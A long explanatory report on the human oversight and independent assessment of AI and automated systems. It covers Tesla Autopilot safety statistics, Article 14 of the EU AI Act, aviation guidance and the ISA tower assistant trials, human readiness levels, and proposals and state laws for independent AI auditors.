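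Tesla's data also misses most crashes because it largely covers those in which an airbag deploys, which NHTSA found were only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Even severe crashes can go unrecorded if the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna. These gaps make both of Tesla's rates look better than they are, and they bias the comparison if they are more common in one kind of driving than the other.

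Road type can distort the comparison much more. Suppose that cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference. Suppose also that 90 per cent of Autopilot miles are on highways, but only 30 per cent of manual miles are. In 100 million miles of each, there will be 28 crashes with Autopilot and 76 without it, so Autopilot will appear 2.7 times as safe. Even if Autopilot increased crashes by half on every type of road, there would be 42 crashes with it, and it would still look much safer than manual driving.

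Comparisons between Teslas and the average American car are also affected by differences such as the age of the cars and who drives them. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually removes some of these differences, but drivers may still switch Autopilot off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving.

Analysts must also decide which crashes to count as Autopilot crashes. In 43 of the 55 accidental overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver cancelled Autosteer. A company that counted only crashes with Autosteer active at impact would attribute these to manual driving. NHTSA's information request covered any crash in which Autopilot had been on during the previous 30 seconds.

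A fair comparison would cover the same drivers in the same model of car, on similar roads in similar weather, with Autopilot on and off. It would include all police-reported crashes and use a window like NHTSA's. NHTSA declined to rank manufacturers by reported crashes because most of Tesla's competitors learn about crashes mainly from customers' claims rather than from the car.

Because the recall software was released gradually, analysts could test whether it worked by comparing Teslas that had it with Teslas that did not in the same week of early 2024. If the updated cars had fewer crashes per Autopilot mile on similar roads, the update would be a likely cause, though owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers. Assigning the order of release at random would have removed that doubt. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions about weekly mileage and crashes would provide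 much of the data, but only Tesla and the agency have them. Small independent studies can't replace this data, because 14 drivers covering 12,000 miles will rarely have a serious crash.

### Sleeping drivers and Congress

On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. He cited an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos of this, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He said NHTSA must make sure manufacturers have adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

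Forty-three videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some of the drivers may have been pretending. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, Tesla's safeguards have allowed drivers to fall asleep while the car was moving. The letter also concerned Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision and that the recall query did not cover. Associated Press (2026) reported in March that NHTSA had escalated a separate investigation into whether that system warns drivers soon enough in fog and other poor visibility.

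Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when the cabin camera is obstructed, or when drivers use hats or sunglasses to defeat it. The agency tested Autopilot with an obscured camera in 2024, but it has not said publicly whether later software performs better.

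## European rules: human oversight in the AI Act and in aviation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Others are AI in products, such as medical devices, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

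### What Article 14 requires

The oversight rules are in Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider who knows that some operators will leave the screen unattended therefore has to plan for that.

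Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Suppose that the supplier of the pump alert from the first section sells it to a city waterworks, since Annex III covers safety components in water supply but not in chemical plants. The supplier could test all five with operators:

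| Clause | What operators must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies | Freeze a sensor reading and count who notices that the alerts have become unreliable |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Mix false alerts with true ones and count how many false ones operators accept |
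| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Show alerts with different confidence figures and check whether operators respond appropriately |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Advise switching to a faulty pump and see whether operators refuse or switch back in time |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Ask for a stop during a busy period and see whether operators can manage without the alerts |

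However, Article 14 doesn't require a test with users, and it sets no sample size or pass mark. The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for disagreement about how much is enough.

Clause 4(b) is the easiest to satisfy on paper. It requires only that operators remain aware of automation bias, so a provider might claim compliance by pointing to a warning in the manual. But an operator who understands automation bias well can still accept a false alert at the end of a night shift.

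Measures left to the deployer are also hard to validate in advance. If the supplier tests the alert with two operators and tells customers to have two on duty, the result is weak evidence of how the alert will work at a waterworks that has one at night. Training may vary between deployers too. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaces a duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy with a duty to take measures that support it.

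Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. But if the same lookalikes mislead both people, the rate could stay close to one in five. A provider could measure this rate by giving pairs of checkers matches it knows to be false. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

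The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives providers some help by explaining Article 14. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act, but the Commission's current text shows no amendments to that article.

### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Article 43 offers two procedures, internal control by the provider (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII), which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law:

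| System | Procedure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses | Provider or notified body |
| Biometrics, where such standards are missing, restricted or not fully applied | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as infrastructure, education, hiring and law enforcement | Annex VI | Provider |
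| Medical devices and certain other regulated products | The product law's own procedure, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements | Usually a notified body |
| Aircraft, air traffic control and cars | The sector's own law | The sector's authorities |

Under *Article 43*, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system that needs an Annex VII assessment.

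Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* confirms that the conformity assessment procedure for most Annex III uses involves no notified body. The provider carries out all three checks in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

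On the IEEE scale, this is internal review at best, because under Annex VI the people who designed the system may also check it. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but that could be a written argument rather than a test. The waterworks' supplier could therefore complete the procedure without watching any operators respond to an alert. Market surveillance authorities can investigate later, but by then the system may be in use.

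The Act's preamble justifies limiting outside assessment, at least at first, by citing the current experience of professional certifiers. The concern is reasonable, since a notified body that knows machinery but not human factors might add cost without finding much. But it is a better reason to train assessors than to rely permanently on providers' own assessments.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and monitors the quality system afterwards. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. A notified body therefore has a stronger role than an FDA reviewer, who relies on the manufacturer's test, although in practice the notified body may rarely recruit its own operators. The provider chooses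 the notified body, and there is a wider dispute over who should select and pay such assessors.

Where product law already requires assessment by an outside body, the provider doesn't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For example, the notified body that examines the colonoscopy software described in the section on medical devices under European device law would also check it against the AI Act. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying all the relevant standards. The manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

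The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law protects people equally well, which could avoid duplicate paperwork. Before limiting the human oversight requirements, the Commission would need to check that the product law covers automation bias as well as screen readability.

### Later dates and a draft standard

Providers do not yet have to meet Article 14. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explain that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers can reasonably object to a requirement when no one has defined how to meet it, but the delay also means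 that more systems will go into use before Article 14 applies.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience do not count. This keeps trivial features out of the high-risk class, but it makes classification depend partly on how the provider describes its product. The supplier of the pump alert might call it a tool for scheduling maintenance, while operators use it to decide whether a pump is about to fail.

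The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to a listing by DIN, the German standards institute (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and it isn't specific to any sector.

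Vatn and Myklebust (2026) explain in *Human factors in the age of AI* that a provider following a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal. Much will depend on whether the final version requires results from representative operators or only a description of the oversight measures. A provider of hiring or infrastructure software can use internal control either way, so for these systems the thoroughness of the check may depend more on the standard than on any outside body.

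### Why aviation has its own rules

Most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 43, does not apply directly to aircraft and air traffic systems. Instead, the Act amended the EU's aviation regulation to require that new detailed rules take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) note in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that this requirement covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars either, so Article 14 would not apply directly to Tesla's Autopilot.

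Legislators chose this arrangement to avoid interfering with these sectors' existing authorities and certification procedures. Aviation authorities know the equipment and the people who use it, while a general AI assessor may not. The disadvantage is that Article 14's requirements apply in the cockpit only if someone writes them into aviation rules. Specialist authorities can also accept untested assumptions about people, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

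The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance to prepare for such rules. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine-learning applications at the lower levels of this scale, up to 2B:

| EASA level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1A | The person takes all decisions; the system may help carry them out |
| 1B | The system supports the person's decisions |
| 2A | The system proposes a solution, which the person accepts or replaces |
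| 2B | The system chooses and acts; the person supervises and can override it |
| 3A | The system decides and acts; the person intervenes only if it asks |
| 3B | The system acts alone |

The guidance sets objectives for applicants seeking approval. The human-factors objectives cover explanations during operations, cooperation between people and AI, interfaces, and the management of errors, failures and workload. They are more specific than Article 14. For example, under one objective, the applicant should define when an explanation will appear, given how urgent the situation is and what the user needs.

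In November 2025, EASA went further with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, including human factors. Public consultation ran until February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether EASA has since adopted the proposal. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues still described the agency's guidance as preliminary and the regulations as not yet formalised.

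### An AI assistant for tower controllers

They also report that no AI-based system is in operational use in cockpits or air traffic control rooms, except for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as weather prediction. The best evidence therefore comes from research prototypes. One of the most developed is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which the EU-funded HAIKU project built for tower controllers at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport.

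ISA proposes the order in which aircraft should land and take off. A machine-learning model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, based on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, and conventional optimisation software calculates the sequence. If an aircraft is approaching too fast, ISA may move it ahead of one that is waiting to take off. The display blinks, highlights the change and gives a short reason.

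A controller who agrees with the new order follows it, while one who disagrees selects the other aircraft and clears it by radio. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. Stroeve and colleagues describe a scenario in which a distracted controller misses a change that puts a departure first, looks back at the screen, and belatedly clears that aircraft for take-off. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its crew has to abandon the landing.

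In spring 2025, eight controllers tried ISA one at a time in a full-scope training simulator of the Alicante tower. They were 23 to 48 years old and had between 3 and 17 years of operational experience. Each received training, then worked through a long scenario with a busy period of 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They could choose whether to use ISA, which ran on a laptop. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them about its usefulness, accuracy and performance. The project had turned some of EASA's objectives into its own criteria:

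| EASA objective | The project's criterion | What controllers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a poor strategy and propose a better one, with reasons | Recognise a poor sequence and suggest a better one | Useful, but sometimes inefficient |
| Tolerate users' errors | Adjust to manual inputs and keep making recommendations | All agreed that it adapted to their decisions |
| Explain clearly and unambiguously | Show explanations for sequences and changes | Clear and helpful |
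| Time explanations to suit the situation | Explain changes with minimum delay and in several levels of detail | Mostly well timed; some wanted longer to react |

Two of the criteria are weaker than the objectives they were meant to test. The objective of tolerating errors was tested by whether ISA adjusted to manual inputs, so ISA could meet the criterion without any controller making a mistake. The objective of clear explanations had a criterion that required only that explanations appear, although the interviews did ask about clarity. An outside reviewer could find such differences by comparing the objectives with the criteria, without access to the simulator.

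The results also consist mainly of controllers' opinions, the kind of measure Bach and colleagues found most common in research on people working with AI. The controllers valued ISA as an extra safety net, and their suggestions, such as making changes more prominent and explanations shorter, should improve it. But the sessions did not test whether they would detect a wrong recommendation.

The project had already identified this risk. Between the first and second rounds of simulation, six people, including three controllers, spent a day working through possible failures. They recommended adding scenarios in which ISA fails, either to a further validation exercise or to later training. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that a simulation like this takes eight people about 90 days, so having ISA give a few wrong recommendations would probably have added little work.

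Even if all eight controllers had rejected a wrong sequence, up to 31 per cent of controllers in general might still accept one (1 − 0.05^(1/8), at 95 per cent confidence). But a single acceptance would have shown the designers a problem to investigate.

The people who assessed ISA were close to the project. HAIKU ran the simulations, and ISA's own designers answered 95 questions about its human factors in a one-day session with specialists. Stroeve and Everdij, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, then evaluated the evidence with Kirwan, who had developed human-factors requirements for HAIKU. They did this work in a separate EU-funded project, but relied on HAIKU's results and did not repeat the simulation with new controllers.

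This was a formative evaluation, in which close involvement is normal and often useful. The design and management teams accepted every example of design advice that Stroeve and colleagues list. The assessors were also critical, judging that safety and human factors might be acceptable or only tolerable, that responsibility and liability might be unacceptable, and that ISA was not ready for tests in an operational tower.

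Any approval would also depend on which version of ISA the controllers had tried. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes HAIKU's tower assistant as able to take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, whereas the version in the 2026 paper only makes recommendations. If the assistant acted by itself, controllers would have to notice an action and stop it in time, as the 737 MAX pilots had to. The eight sessions would provide little evidence about whether they could.

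### Human readiness levels

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with NASA's nine technology readiness levels. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society developed a matching scale, ANSI/HFES 400, for how ready a technology is for its intended users in its intended setting. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research and requirements on both scales. Stroeve and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which the table below shortens for the remaining levels:

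| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Modelling and tests of single tasks are complete |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Users have tried prototypes in realistic simulations of part of the job |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The design for users is mature and works in a high-fidelity simulator or the real setting |
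| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Representative users have tested it there with the system's hardware and software |
| 8 | The completed system has passed its tests | Representative users have tested the completed system in operations, and it has approval |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in operation | The same, with systematic monitoring of people and system together |

The two levels should advance together, but nothing ensures that they do. When airlines received the 737 MAX, MCAS was part of a completed and certified aircraft, which corresponds to technology level 8. But pilots had faced a false activation only in Boeing's simulator tests, which left out the resulting alerts, so human readiness for that failure was arguably no higher than level 5. This rating relies on hindsight, but a reviewer who compared the two levels before certification would have had a reason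 to ask for a test with airline pilots and all the alerts.

The gap is easy to overlook because engineers can raise the technology level without involving users. The supplier of the pump alert could demonstrate a working prototype in its operational environment by running the model on live data at the waterworks for six months, with nobody looking at the output. If operators had tried only single tasks on a mock-up, human readiness would still be at level 4.

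Stroeve and colleagues place the final ISA prototype at level 5 on both scales. It reached level 5 on the human scale even though nobody had tested whether controllers would detect wrong advice, because the definition requires completed evaluations but doesn't specify which failures they must include. A customer should therefore ask for a list of the failures that users faced, as well as the level.

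Vatn and Myklebust, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, recommend ANSI/HFES 400 as one usable method but consider the lack of human-factors standards for modern AI a significant gap. They point out that the next edition of IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, will refer clearly to AI and cybersecurity but still treat human factors in a limited and largely implicit way. The draft European standard on oversight, which appeared after they wrote in May 2026, may fill part of the gap.

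They also argue that machine-learning systems have no clear point where development ends and use begins, because developers keep retraining them. A readiness level describes only the version that users tried, so it may fall after an update even if the software works better. Stroeve and colleagues limit their framework to systems that do not change during operation, since an adaptive system has no stable design to assess.

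## Proposals for independent AI assessors: who selects, pays and checks them

A company whose product needs an outside assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor, even when the assessor is a European notified body. Some researchers and lawmakers want to change this for AI by creating independent verification organisations (IVOs). These licensed bodies of experts would assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness.

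Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed design in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They work for organisations that might gain business from such a scheme, and nobody has tried the whole design, so its value depends on its reasoning and the precedents behind it.

AI companies already admit some outside evaluators, but they largely decide what the evaluators test and what becomes public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed.

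### What an assessment would cover

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to base assessment requirements on the risk of each use. If a company used the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, only the screening might need an IVO. Most American proposals instead focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which leaves out much of what a hospital or waterworks needs to know before it buys a product.

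Each finding would apply only under the conditions stated in the record: the software version, the operating environment, the users and operators, and which decisions people make. A finding about one workplace would therefore not apply to another with different staffing. A new software version would need a fresh review, and monitoring would continue after deployment.

This boundary would record much of what a human-factors reviewer needs. It wouldn't require the IVO to watch anyone use the system, although Kalkar and colleagues list simulated experiments and interviews among the skills assessment teams should have.

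### Selecting and paying the assessor

A company that can choose among assessors may look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

A company can obtain a favourable report by shopping around, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a device has a dangerous fault that a competent assessor will miss 30 per cent of the time. A company that commissions three separate assessments and publishes the most favourable has a 66 per cent chance of a clean report (1 − 0.7³). Competent usability teams often miss problems that other teams find, so the assumption is plausible.

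Under the proposal, a fund administrator would assign the assessor with the help of an independent committee. IVOs would bid by submitting an assessment plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. The company could object that an assessor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, which would pay IVOs for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of how many faults they found. Part of the fund would pay for retesting and replication, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto. That money could cover a second test with new users, which NRC and FDA reviews don't normally include.

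Kalkar and colleagues base the fees on two American precedents. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. Both show that an industry can pay for its own oversight without controlling it. However, public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for how to fund the overseer, but not for preventing companies from choosing their assessors.

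*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that is closer to the proposal. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had some of their readings rechecked, and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

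This is strong evidence that the arrangement as a whole can change what auditors report. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than human-factors findings. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but a second team testing a medical device needs new users, who may behave differently.

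### Access and publication

An assessor who sees only what the company offers may do little more than endorse the company's own claims. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish information about how developers built a model from information about how people use it, such as operating logs, complaints and records of human oversight. Organisations that use AI often don't collect this usage information, and they rarely have the developer's information either.

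The IVO proposal cites a case from Michigan, where the unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer for data from its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits. The proposal would require developers to share relevant information with an IVO assessing another organisation's use of their model.

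The IVO would list the evidence it needs before testing starts, and the body that licenses IVOs would judge whether the requests were proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company could pass by withholding records that might show a failure.

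Companies have some good reasons to restrict access, including trade secrets and security. The plan would allow confidentiality agreements and secure rooms from which assessors can't copy material. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes a more general trade-off in which assessors lose credibility as they gain access. Embedded evaluators, for example, may see more than an outsider but work every day with the people they are assessing.

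Even an unpaid assessor may need a company's goodwill to get access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from the research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with AI developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten the group's existence. An assessor whose work relied mainly on privileged access might find it much harder to publish a damaging report.

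The plan would limit a company's power to suppress such a report. The licensing body would receive the full findings, and the public would get a statement of the scope, overall result and limitations. The company could correct faults and dispute conclusions, but unresolved disagreements would stay on the record. These rules should prevent selective publication, but outside researchers may not get enough detail to reanalyse a user test because the full report would remain confidential.

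### Qualifications, methods and forensic science

Licensing is meant to keep unqualified assessors out of the market. Kalkar and colleagues would license an IVO only for specified kinds of work, so expertise in AI tutors would not qualify it to assess cyberattacks. They argue that the licensing body need not be part of the government, and cite ABET, a private non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria and periodic reassessment.

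A licence is not enough, though. The credit rating agencies had government designation before the 2008 financial crisis. There are also few established tests of competence for AI assessors on which to base a licence, and current evaluators often share professional networks and opinions with the staff of the companies they assess.

Forensic science has faced similar difficulties, and its most basic lesson is that expertise and good intentions don't protect people from bias. An assessor's expectations can affect which evidence she notices and how she reports it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a record linking each finding to the evidence and decisions behind it. They would also exclude assessors who own shares in the company or whose immediate family does. An IVO could go further in a user test by having someone score the recordings without knowing which result the company wants.

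Forensic laboratories also test their analysts' proficiency, sometimes by mixing test cases into routine work so the analysts don't know which cases are tests. This helps show whether analysts work as carefully on routine cases as they do when they know they are being tested. A certification body could test human-factors assessors in the same way by giving them recordings that contain known use errors.

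A test that scores assessors on how many known errors they find would need to include many errors. An assessor who finds 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60 per cent on the test, but her true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). A short test could identify a very poor assessor but couldn't reliably rank two reasonably good ones.

Even a competent assessor can reach a wrong conclusion with a poor method, as the Halden experiments suggested. Forensic science addresses this with "scientific foundation reviews", which examine the empirical evidence for a method and the conditions under which it works.

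Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar validation studies for AI assessments and want IVOs to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. They also cite the NRC's practice of comparing computer models of reactors with experimental data. For human factors, the equivalent would be to follow products after a user test and check whether the test predicted the errors people made in service. This would take years, so the plan would introduce requirements gradually as methods improve.

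### Checking assessors and holding them liable

Assessors may cut corners if nobody examines their work. The licensing body would review a mix of assessments chosen at random, those with the most serious consequences and those that drew credible complaints. Kalkar and colleagues model this on the PCAOB's inspections of financial audits. If an IVO's conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it could lose new assignments and eventually its licence.

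Random checks are particularly valuable because a company that benefits from a lenient assessment is unlikely to complain about it. The licensing body would not assess AI products itself, so it wouldn't be reviewing its own work. It could still become too friendly with the industry, and the plan relies partly on published rules and annual audits of the fund to prevent this.

The plan would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess. This ban is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to their clients. An auditor who earns more from consulting than from auditing may be reluctant to upset the client.

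Liability is harder to settle because assessors who face no penalty for carelessness have less reason to be thorough, while those who might owe damages after any accident may refuse difficult work or hedge every conclusion. In June 2026, a federal discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposed protecting independent verification organisations (IVOs) from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

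Connecticut has set up a pilot programme in which companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a law also shielded assessors from lawsuits, an injured user might face a company that can cite a favourable report and be unable to sue the assessor who wrote it carelessly. Kalkar and colleagues treat the findings of an independent verification organisation (IVO) as evidence and leave courts and regulators to decide what follows from them. A favourable report would then be less likely to protect a company automatically, though a judge or jury might still give it too much weight.

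### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Independent assessors also need a procedure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) presents one that covers an AI system from its original purpose to its monitoring in use. The researchers prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want assessors to examine how an organisation developed a system as well as its results, and to suggest improvements along the way.

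They set themselves five requirements. The framework had to:

- examine both the development process and its outcomes;
- cover every stage and everyone involved, including users and people affected by the system;
- give assessors clear instructions;
- lead to concrete recommendations;
- have empirical evidence that it is usable and effective.

The assessor starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage. She then interviews those people using prepared questions, examines material such as data and test results, and rates the system against a table of good practices. The final report follows a template that includes recommendations.

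Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents for a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

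This was a useful formative test of the framework, but Kim and colleagues tested their own framework in both trials. They did not establish whether a second team would reach the same conclusions, or whether an ordinary review would have found the same problems. They define a framework as effective only if using it causes the desired result, and two trials and six expert opinions can't demonstrate that. They acknowledge that this will take larger and longer studies.

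Their definition of "third party" is also broad. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include an employee of the same company. Even an outside assessor may lose some independence by recommending changes during development, as in multi-stage validation.

The assessor could learn from the interviews that nobody had asked users about an interface, or that staff feel unable to challenge the system. For a safety-critical product, the assessor would also need results from a user test.

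### Objections to badly built schemes

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, supports careful policymaking on outside assessment but warns that it is easy to get wrong. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a poor scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

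A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A medical scheme could fail in a similar way if it required hospitals to audit a sepsis model's accuracy but not whether nurses respond to its alerts.

Bogen, who works at the centre, also criticises vague terms that allow "checkbox compliance". Buyers could easily misread the phrase "third-party assessment". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, explains that developers use some outside assessments mainly for specialist expertise or extra capacity, and less to evaluate claims about a model's safety. Assessments of this kind can be valuable, but they aren't independent checks.

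Assessors and AI developers may also think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues quote the centre's warning about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and developers. Separate payment would not solve this, because financially independent assessors can still share developers' assumptions, as FAA staff shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

Industry critics object that governments are requiring audits too early. When Illinois was considering its law, the trade group TechNet said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

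An accounting firm can check whether a developer followed a written procedure, but it may not be able to judge whether the procedure makes anyone safer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that other assurance professions built their supporting institutions over decades. Waiting for a mature profession would leave companies to assess themselves, so it seems reasonable to begin with limited audits, provided that auditors don't claim to have checked more than they did.

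*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the largest developers. There is a case for this, because there are few of them, qualified assessors are scarce, and a very capable model could cause irreversible harm. But assessors will tend to develop methods for the work the law requires. If that work never involves users, hospitals and waterworks may find that no experienced assessor can help them.

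### What Illinois and California require

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Accounts differ on whether New York's earlier law requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists mandatory audits among the features Illinois added to the California and New York model.

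Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits begin in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially met these and related duties, such as publishing reports on new models, and assesses its internal controls.

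The audit is closer to verification than validation because the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer with weak thresholds could follow them and receive a good report. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News, but private citizens can't sue under the act.

From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law to register with the state. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) also bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning to an audit anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

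An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later may still have a reason to be lenient.

A separate Californian law, SB 813, lets organisations apply for official designation as IVOs, but it doesn't require any company to use one. The table compares the two laws on audits and auditors with the plan for IVOs:

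| | Kalkar and colleagues | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Fund administrator | Developer | No rule |
| Who pays | Pooled company fees | Developer; payment can't depend on the results | Reasonable payment for the audit is allowed |
| Access | Set by the assessment plan; an arbitrator settles disputes | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | No right of access; the report must state any gaps |
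| Qualifications | Licence for specified work | Demonstrated competence | Registration; auditors must have the necessary skills |
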